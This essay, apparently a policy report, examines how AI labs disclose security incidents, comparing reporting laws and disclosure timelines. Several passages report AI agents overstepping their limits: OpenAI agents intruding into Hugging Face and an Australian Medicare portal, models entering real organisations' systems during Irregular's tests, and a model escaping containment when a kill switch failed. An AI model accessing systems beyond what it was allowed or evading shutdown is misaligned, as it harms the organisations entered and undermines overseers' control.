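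A way to stop a model took longer still to develop. In August, OpenAI was still working on a tool to halt tests quickly. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's "kill switch" failed in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that also stops it if Control Room itself breaks down. That claim is exact enough to test. METR's new assignment includes an assessment of monitoring at OpenAI, so it would be natural to ask METR to time a few unannounced stops.

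During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks a lab should have before continuing a major training run. The guidelines include investigating incidents. If OpenAI follows them, an unfinished investigation could delay its next model, which would give the company a strong reason to finish investigating.

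EconoTimes reports that under the November statement, employees can propose an incident for publication, and disagreements go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of the company's safety leaders. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something therefore has to persuade colleagues. OpenAI could make the process more convincing by publishing how many incidents employees proposed each quarter and how many it disclosed, or by giving an outsider a vote.

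### What a lab may keep back

Even a candid lab has to leave some things out of its report. It should tell readers that it has withheld information and why. Depending on the reason, it can then either give a date for releasing the information or let an outside reviewer see all of it and judge whether the omission matters.

A lab can withhold details of an unpatched flaw until a repair is available and people have had time to install it. This delay can be short. OpenAI named the product with the flaw a week after its first notice of the Hugging Face intrusion, and explained more in its August report. A lab should also set a final date for disclosure in case the vendor never produces a repair. Many security researchers allow 90 days.

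**Police work.** Police may want a lab to withhold details that would alert a thief that the theft has been discovered. They should make the request in writing and give an end date, because a lab that cites only "an ongoing investigation" could mean its own. Such a request rarely justifies leaving victims unprotected for long. It is also a weak reason to withhold details after an intrusion by AI agents, because the lab already has the agents under its control and no suspect can flee.

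A lab shouldn't publish the names or conversations that an intruder stole. It can publish how many people were affected and what kind of data was stolen, and privately tell each person what the intruder took. The same applies to a company's property. OpenAI disclosed that its agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and it didn't need to publish the code to do so.

Whether to name an affected company is a harder question. OpenAI's report refers to one as "Organization 1" and states that the investigation found no effect on it beyond the misuse of one customer's account. It names another, the cloud company Modal, and quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform was not compromised. Because Organization 1 is unnamed, readers can't check the report's account with the company, as they can with Modal. If a victim wants to stay anonymous, the lab should respect that,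 state that the victim chose anonymity, and give the name to a reviewer.

**Trade secrets.** In a private report for OpenAI, METR's researchers quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed part of a name that one agent had given itself. Outsiders can't tell whether such a detail would help a competitor. They can rely to some extent on METR, which saw the originals and said that the unmarked removals did not affect its conclusions.

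A trade secret can stay valuable for years, so a release date is of little use, and giving an outside reviewer access is a better check on what the lab withholds. The lab should not claim trade secrecy to withhold facts that are merely embarrassing, such as how long an old password kept working.

**Legal privilege.** American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and much of what they prepare for a lawsuit. A company that expects lawsuits after a breach therefore often has its lawyers hire the forensic firm, hoping that the firm's findings will be protected too. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an expert "retained to assist counsel", which fits this practice but does not show that OpenAI withheld any of the firm's findings.

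Under this practice, a company may learn less about its own breach because it is afraid of having to share what it learns. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, restrict the firms' contact with the company's staff, and limit who may read the findings. Some lawyers do not let the firm write a report at all.

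Labs have some reason to fear that a breach report will be used against them in court. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic firm's report on its breach. But legal privilege protects communications with lawyers and their advice, not the underlying facts. A lab can publish when the access began, what the intruder reached and what the lab has repaired, while withholding its lawyers' opinion of who might sue. OpenAI's 37-page report, written with outside lawyers as partners in the response, is evidence that privilege need not prevent detailed reporting. A lab should also disclose whether a separate forensic report exists, and use at least one reviewer who does not work for its lawyers.

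### A reviewer the lab does not invite

CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood all worked on the incident because OpenAI asked them to. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not need an invitation from Microsoft to investigate the theft of the company's signing key. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders, to study major cyber incidents somewhat as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its members were senior officials and security experts from private companies.

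The Board could question a company, hear from its customers and outside experts, compare their accounts, and publish its findings and recommendations. It could not fine anyone or compel a company to produce evidence, so it relied on cooperation. Even so, it got Microsoft to correct a public explanation that the company had left in place for months. A reviewer can keep asking questions in this way if the company has no power to dismiss it or edit its findings.

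In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissals stopped the Board's investigation into how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had got into American telecommunications companies.

A new board for AI incidents would need the power to demand logs and interviews, which the old one lacked, because a lab with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate. It would also have to deal with conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for a lab or hope to. The threat of lawsuits would still make companies guarded, but aviation offers a partial remedy. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports out of lawsuits for damages, though injured people can still use the underlying facts. Under a similar rule, a lab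 could answer an investigator's questions knowing that the board's report could not be used against it in such a lawsuit.

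## Legal deadlines and the incidents they miss

Labs already have some duties to report breaches, even without such a board. These duties come from eight sets of rules, one of which is unfinished and two of which take effect on 1 January 2027. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union wrote theirs for AI developers. The rest protect personal data, essential services or investors, and apply to a lab only when its breach affects one of these. As a result, a lab that leaks customers' home addresses may have 72 hours to tell a European regulator, while a private American lab that loses the weights of its most dangerous model may not have to report it to its own state.

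### Three state laws

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs cross. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

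- unauthorised access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

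The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California requires the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the lab was using the model internally. It doesn't require the cause, the scope or the repairs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, but starting in 2027 the Office will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary without names. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

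New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law in almost the same words, but sets a much shorter deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but City & State (2025) reports that legislative leaders got her to accept the stricter version.

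When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Suppose a lab finds signs of an incident on a Monday and proves it three weeks later. In California, the lab could argue that it discovered the incident only when it had proof, and then take another 15 days to report it. In New York, the 72 hours would probably start on that Monday.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its deadline matches New York's 72 hours, according to the law firm Skadden's comparison of the three deadlines in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

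From 2028, Illinois also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an outside audit every year. The auditor checks whether the lab follows its own published safety framework, which must cover how the lab protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The lab must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could therefore expose a badly handled breach, though perhaps a year after it happened.

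### Without an injury, there is usually nothing to report

The condition "that results in death or bodily injury" determines whether most thefts of model weights must be reported. It almost certainly applies to access and modification as well as copying, because all three share the object "the model weights" and the condition comes after that object. Access without an injury is therefore almost certainly not reportable. Even the theft of weights that could help someone build a biological weapon would not be reportable until somebody is hurt, although an injury as minor as a broken arm would be enough.

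The provision on catastrophic risk doesn't fill this gap. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A person copying the weights doesn't meet this condition. In New York, a fall in share value, including the lab's own, also doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

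The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks for the same reason. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights becomes one only after it leads to an injury, so the rule can require a warning about further injuries but not about the first.

Unauthorised use of a restricted model is even further from what SB 53 covers. Someone who types requests through another person's account does not access the weights, so the use would not count under the first provision even if it led to an injury. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The state centre that issued the bulletin about it is part of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, but the bulletin does not show that Anthropic filed one.

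The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It listed theft of weights, unauthorised access to them, and "unauthorized use of a frontier model", as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered a stolen model before anyone was hurt, and perhaps the use of a restricted one. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's wording. Companies benefit from having one definition across several states, but New York's original was more useful.

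All three state laws also forbid a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab keeps saying that only approved organisations can use a dangerous model while it knows that others are using it, the statement is arguably illegal. Once the lab has shut out the unapproved users, the statement is true again, and the lab can repeat it without mentioning that they had access. The New York State Assembly bill *A. 11636* (2026) would have outside verifiers check such statements every year, but it would not change the reporting deadlines or definitions.

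### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. On that definition alone, a lab could argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it causes one of these harms.

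The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further, setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of model weights. The deadline comes from the Code, although *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, attributes it to the EU AI Act. The Act sets deadlines in days only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not for a lab's general-purpose models.

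The deadline runs from when the lab becomes aware of the incident. Labs have two days to report the most serious category, disruption of critical infrastructure, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and the root cause. This is closer to a remediation report than anything the American states require. Signatories must also follow news reports for signs of incidents, so they cannot ignore a breach because they first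 learned of it from a journalist.

Providers don't have to follow the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and that the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. A lab that hasn't signed is still bound by Article 55, but it has more room to argue about what counts as serious and how much delay is undue. The reports go to the AI Office, and the public has no automatic right to read them.

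### Rules for data, services and investors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company established in the EU, and to companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. A company that becomes aware of a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must describe the kinds of data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the measures it is taking. If the risk to those people is high, it must also tell them directly. A supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay.

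The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Although people don't usually think of model weights as personal data, stealing them might also be a data breach if someone could extract real people's details from them.

The EU's NIS2 directive protects services that the economy depends on. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet may well count as a cloud provider, because the EU includes online software services in that category, though national authorities could disagree. NIS2 covers "significant" incidents, and for cloud providers the Commission has specified that these include incidents capable of exposing trade secrets. The provider owes three reports:

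- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, which indicates whether the cause looks malicious and whether other countries may be affected;
- a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact;
- a final report within a month of the notification, with a detailed description, the likely root cause and the repairs.

An authority can inform the public, or make the company do so, if people need to know.

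The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The notice covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

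The company can postpone the notice only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days. It can be extended by up to 30 more, and in extraordinary cases involving national security by up to another 60. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC.

This rule does not apply to private labs. Anthropic filed for a share sale in October 2026 and will come under the rule once the sale goes ahead. Of the eight rules, this is the only one under which the first report is a public notice. But its test is whether an incident is material, meaning important to investors. Strangers might use a dangerous model for two weeks and cost a large company almost nothing, while a billing fraud that endangers nobody could be material.

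A lab that works for the US military may also have to report cyber incidents to the Department of War. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to do so. The table omits this duty because it comes with a particular kind of contract, but it does include the proposed federal rule known as CIRCIA.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | When the clock starts | First deadline | Contents | What the public sees |
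|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any internal use | A yearly summary without names |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if the model is developed or operating in New York | Critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any internal use | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 |
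| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | A yearly summary without names, from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident, defined by harm | No fixed point | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Nothing automatically |
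| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Becoming aware | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Timeline, harm, chain of events, root cause, repairs | Nothing automatically |
| GDPR | Companies handling personal data in the EU or of people there | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | Becoming aware | 72 hours | Kinds of data, number of people, consequences, measures | Affected people hear directly if the risk is high |
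| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers | Significant incident | Becoming aware | 24 hours | Whether the cause looks malicious and crosses borders | Whatever the authority decides people need |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | Material cyber incident | The decision that it is material | 4 business days | Nature, scope, timing, effect on the business | The whole notice |
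| CIRCIA, as proposed | Larger organisations in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | A formal incident report, with later supplements | Nothing automatically |

### Two invented cases

Both cases involve a hypothetical American lab that has $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in Europe, and has signed the EU Code. In each case, its staff find the evidence at 09:00 on Wednesday 14 April 2027.

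In the first case, four outsiders have been using a restricted model since 31 March through a vendor employee's login. The logs contain requests for simple programs, and there is no known harm to anyone. The lab cuts off their access within an hour.

In the second, hackers working for a foreign government have copied the complete weights of the lab's best model. The staff find the transfer in the network records and have little doubt that it was the theft of the weights. As far as they know, nobody has used the copy yet.

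| Rule | Strangers use the restricted model | A state copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No duty | No duty until someone is hurt |
| New York and Illinois | No duty | No duty until someone is hurt |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear. If the breach is serious, Monday 19 April | Monday 19 April, with the first update by 17 May |
| GDPR | 09:00 on Saturday 17 April, if the login exposed personal data and puts people at risk | 09:00 on Saturday 17 April, if the hackers also took personal data, or could extract it from the weights, and people are at risk |
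| NIS2, if the lab is a cloud provider | Probably no duty | Warning by 09:00 on Thursday 15 April, notification by 09:00 on Saturday 17 April, final report by 17 May |
| SEC rule, private lab | No duty | No duty |
| SEC rule, listed lab | Four business days after the lab decides the breach is material, if it does | Thursday 22 April, if the lab decides on Friday 16 April |
| CIRCIA, if in force as proposed | Unclear. If the incident is substantial, 09:00 on Saturday 17 April | 09:00 on Saturday 17 April |

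The unclear entries in the first case depend on how words like "serious" are interpreted. Using someone else's login is a cyberattack in ordinary speech, but a lab could reasonably doubt that four people making simple programs amounts to a serious one under the Code. The best argument for reporting is that the lab had restricted the model because of what it could do, so it had already judged unauthorised access to be serious. If in doubt, the lab should report. The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice.

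NIS2 probably doesn't apply in the first case because the strangers did not threaten the service and took no trade secrets. The vendor may have its own duties if personal data was involved. Otherwise, the vendor only has to notify the lab as fast as their contract requires, so the lab should include a deadline, preferably 24 hours or less.

In the second case, the timing of the Code's updates and final report depends on when the lab has resolved the theft of weights. It makes sense to treat the theft as resolved once the lab has secured its own systems and established what the thief took, and to treat later misuse as a new incident. The thief keeps the copy, so if the incident lasted as long as the danger, the lab would have to send the AI Office 13 updates a year indefinitely, and the final report would never fall due.

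If the lab is publicly traded, the attorney general might well agree to a delay, since publishing the notice could reveal to a foreign intelligence service that the lab has detected its intrusion. If the attorney general granted every extension, the notice would be due on 20 August, 120 days after the original deadline.

Suppose a criminal group obtains the stolen model and uses it to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The lab learns this at 09:00 on Tuesday 14 September. It must report to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on 17 September and to California by 29 September. California would receive its first compulsory report 168 days after the lab discovered the theft.

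A private lab could meet every deadline in both cases without telling the public. It would report to authorities in confidence, and the only other people entitled to notice would be those whose personal data was at high risk. Seven of the eight sets of rules require notifications, but only the SEC's requires a public notice, and none requires a public remediation report.

### A federal duty to report

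The federal rule closest to taking effect comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. Congress left the details to the cyber defence agency CISA, which published a proposal in April 2024. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, CISA missed its target of publishing the final rule in September 2026 and sent it to the White House's budget office for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Nobody has to report under it until it is final and in effect, which National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* forecasts for early 2027.

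CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA would probably cover the large AI labs, though it was not written with AI in mind. It applies to most organisations above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology. They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. A substantial loss of confidentiality would count, and it is hard to think of a more substantial one for a lab than the loss of its weights. The rule could therefore be the first general American one to require a private lab to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt. CISA may still narrow it, and the reports would be confidential.

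In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a bill to create a federal database of AI security incidents. Reporting would have been voluntary, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

All three state laws let a lab comply by following a designated federal standard, provided the standard is at least as strict and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA has the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois, but its purpose is to protect infrastructure, so the states might not accept it as a substitute. Even if New York did, a lab would still have to send the state a copy of each report.

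Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* summarises companies' objections to CIRCIA, one of which is the volume of reports. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. If each sent one report a year, the agency would receive about 866 a day, and staff could easily miss the few that mattered. This is a good argument for a higher threshold in CIRCIA, but a weak one against a duty limited to frontier labs, because there are so few of them.

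Labs would have a better case against vague triggers. "Substantial", "serious" and "reasonable belief" all invite argument in the middle of an emergency, and a cautious lawyer may advise reporting everything while a bolder one advises reporting nothing. For frontier models, lawmakers could write a much more concrete list:

- someone without permission copied any part of a frontier model's weights;
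- someone without permission used a model that the lab had publicly said was under restriction;
- an intruder reached the systems that store weights, whether or not the lab can show copying.

A list like this will sometimes cover harmless incidents, such as a contractor trying a restricted model by mistake, and the report can then be two sentences long. The list will also miss kinds of incident that nobody has thought of yet, so it would need a general clause too, but the obvious cases would no longer depend on that clause.

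Duplicate filings are a burden. In the second invented case, a listed lab could owe reports to the AI Office, a NIS2 authority, a data protection regulator, CISA and the SEC, all within eight days of finding the theft. The people who know the facts would also be trying to get the intruder out. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that the drafters of the CIRCIA rule have paid attention to fitting it into existing requirements. CIRCIA would also excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. A shared form would help more, since most of these authorities want roughly the same information in the first week.

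Companies also worry about handing over sensitive details. A government collection of labs' security weaknesses would attract the same hackers who want the weights, and in January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. A first report should therefore be sparse, telling the authority that the weights were stolen without describing the network they were stolen from.

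### Why there are several reports, and a voluntary timetable

The EU's rules require companies to report different things at different times. This answers the remaining objection to a deadline of a few days, which is that companies have to report before they know the facts and will get some things wrong, as Microsoft did about the stolen signing key. The objection would be strong if companies had to file a single, complete report.

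NIS2's preamble gives two reasons for reporting in stages. Swift reports help to stop an incident spreading and let the victim ask for help, while detailed reports let others learn from it. With only one deadline, lawmakers have to give up one of these benefits, because a report due in 24 hours won't identify the cause, and one due in two months leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime. Three reports take more work, but the first can be very short because it needs only what the company already knows.

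A company that has promised an interim report has to keep investigating after the news coverage fades. The report also lets it correct an earlier mistake with less embarrassment than a special announcement would cause. According to act legal, the Commission is also concerned that evidence of how an incident began is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices. Having to write a first report on the second day makes a lab more likely to ask whether anyone has stopped the automatic deletion of logs, though it can't restore those already lost.

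The American state laws require only the first stage, in which a lab files a short description that it may later amend. New York could add the later stages without a new statute, because S. 8828 lets the office that runs the scheme consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. The requirement would still cover only incidents that meet the narrow definition.

No law requires a private lab to tell the public about either hypothetical case, so a lab that wants people to believe its safety claims needs its own timetable. It can use the same reporting stages as the laws and count each deadline from detection.

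| When | Who hears | What the lab reports | Closest legal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of detection | Partners and authorities that can act on it | That someone got in, whether it looks deliberate, and what they should do now | NIS2 early warning |
| Within 72 hours | Everyone the breach affects, and the authorities | First estimate of scope, and which credentials the lab has cancelled | GDPR, NIS2, New York and Illinois |
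| Within 7 days | The public | What kind of model the intruder reached, whether weights were within reach, what is still unknown, and the date of the next update | SEC notice |
| Every four weeks | The public | New findings, corrections and unfinished repairs | EU Code updates |
| Within 60 days of ending the access | The public | The full remediation report | EU Code final report |

Labs will resist the public notice more than any other stage. Its seven-day deadline is slightly stricter than the SEC's rule in the second invented case, where the listed lab's notice was due on the eighth day. But the notice doesn't have to explain how the intruder got in, and by then the lab has already given most of the information in it to other people. The lab can also postpone the notice if the police or a security agency asks in writing.

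The last deadline falls 60 days after the intruder's access ends. The Code counts its 60 days from the day the incident is resolved, but a lab can put off that day by leaving one small repair unfinished. The end of access is harder to put off because the logs show when it happened. In the first invented case, the lab ended the access on 14 April, so its report would be due on 13 June. In the second, the intruder copied the weights and so never loses access to the model. The lab should therefore count from the day it shut the intruder out of its systems.

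When an investigation takes longer than 60 days, the lab should publish what it has at that point, label the rest unknown and continue the updates. If it removes anything sensitive, it can follow the rule that New York will apply to labs' published safety documents. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law, 2026) will require the developer to describe, as far as is safe, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the complete version for five years.

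## How long labs have taken to disclose

Few incidents have enough public dates to compare with this timetable. Of the nine cases in the next two tables, only the intrusion at Hugging Face has an exact date for all five steps. The first table covers breaches of labs, and the second covers AI-agent intrusions. A dash means no date is publicly known.

### Breaches of labs

| Breach | Access began | Lab detected it | Affected parties heard | Public heard, and from whom | Full report |
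|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff, in April 2023 | July 2024, from The New York Times | – |
| OpenAI customers' data at Mixpanel | By 9 November 2025 | Between 9 and 25 November 2025 | From about 26 November 2025 | 26 November 2025, from OpenAI | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, by the group's account | By 21 April 2026 | – | 21 April 2026, from Bloomberg | – |

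In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times made this public in July 2024. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but decided against a public statement because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

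The public therefore learned of the breach at least 14 months after OpenAI did. The executives' reasoning would make sense at a bank, where customer data is the main thing a thief can take, but a frontier lab's technology may matter more to outsiders than its customer list. The executives may have been right about the intruder, but nobody outside the company could check their judgement until a newspaper reported the breach.

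OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel breach much faster. Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on 8 November 2025, according to its notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had got in and exported a dataset. Both dates can be right if Mixpanel noticed the messages a day before it noticed the theft.

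Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI does not say when. If that warning came on 9 November, OpenAI waited 17 days before telling the public.

OpenAI could fairly reply that it didn't know whose names were in the dataset until it had a copy. Even without a list of names, a short early warning that a supplier had lost some customer data would have helped the people affected, because the thief had their names and email addresses throughout and could have been sending them fraudulent messages they had no reason to expect.

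OpenAI also had to correct the notice, which first described the people affected as users of its developer platform. On 19 December, 23 days after publishing the notice, OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent requests to its help centre. The company says it had identified all of them from the start and contacted them at the same time as everyone else. If so, only the public notice was incomplete. The correction is dated and appears at the top of the page.

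Of these three breaches, OpenAI announced the one that involved customers' personal data, and journalists revealed the other two. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this split because most deadlines for reporting a breach come from laws on personal data.

### Four labs and one testing company

Irregular is a startup that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for several labs. In May 2026, models from four of those labs entered real organisations' systems during its tests. The table lists these cases and two other intrusions by OpenAI's agents.

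| Lab, and whose systems its agents entered | Access began | Lab detected it | Affected parties heard | Public heard, and from whom | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations, in Irregular's tests | By May | By late July | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | In parts, from August |
| OpenAI: in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | – | By August | – |
| Meta: one company, in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | – | 5 August, from Meta | – |
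| Google: three companies, in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | – | 18 September, from Google after a press inquiry | – |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 26 August |

Irregular says that the cases at all four labs were part of the same issue and that it told the labs in late July (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). But Anthropic said it had discovered its three cases itself, by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). Both accounts may be true, for example if Anthropic found its cases and told Irregular, which then warned the other labs. Irregular has not said publicly when it first noticed the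 problem, so it is unclear how early between May and late July anyone could have warned the victims.

Anthropic went public on 30 July and Google on 18 September, 50 days later. Associated Press reports that Google disclosed its cases after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. If Irregular told Google when it says it did, Google had known for at least seven weeks. Google may well have privately told the three companies its model had entered, but no date for this is public. Its other customers might also have wanted to know that Google's model had done this too, though Google could argue that private notice was enough because the public had already heard about the faulty test environment from Anthropic and Meta.

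The staggered announcements also gave the public a misleading picture. Constantin argues that four labs independently losing control of their models would be a story about what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment reflects how labs manage a supplier. For weeks, people who followed the news had reason to believe the incidents were independent. An Irregular spokesperson said in August that Meta's case involved the issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, but Irregular did not connect all four cases until September. A joint notice in late July could have explained the shared cause. It would have been hard to arrange among competitors, but Irregular could have published one without naming its clients.

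These four cases share a cause, so they are weaker evidence about the models than four unrelated cases would be. The shared cause doesn't excuse what the models did, because the organisations they entered were real.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to the Associated Press.

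Whether he was right depends on when OpenAI detected the access, which it has not disclosed. If it found the access on 8 September while searching old records, it told the government in two days, and its failure was in monitoring. If it found the access in July, it waited weeks to tell the government. The 84 days are consistent with either account, so that figure alone does not measure OpenAI's candour.

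The Australian government then took another 14 days to tell the public. That is a reasonable time to find out what an intruder reached, and by then the government could report that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies and that the agent had accessed no personal information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI makes the same kind of access sound worse, referring to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, the Australian description is more precise, and it comes from the victim, which had no obvious reason to play the incident down.

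### The intervals

The next table shows how long each lab took to notice an incident and, separately, how long it then took to tell the public. For the cases in Irregular's tests, "late July" is taken to mean 21 to 31 July, and the lab is assumed to have detected the incident when Irregular messaged it. If a lab knew earlier, it took longer to disclose than the table shows.

| Case | Start to detection | Detection to public notice | Start to public notice |
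|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging | – | At least 14 months | At least 14 months |
| Mixpanel | – | 1 to 17 days | At least 17 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 14 days | Up to 14 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | At least 51 days | Up to 9 days | At least 60 days |
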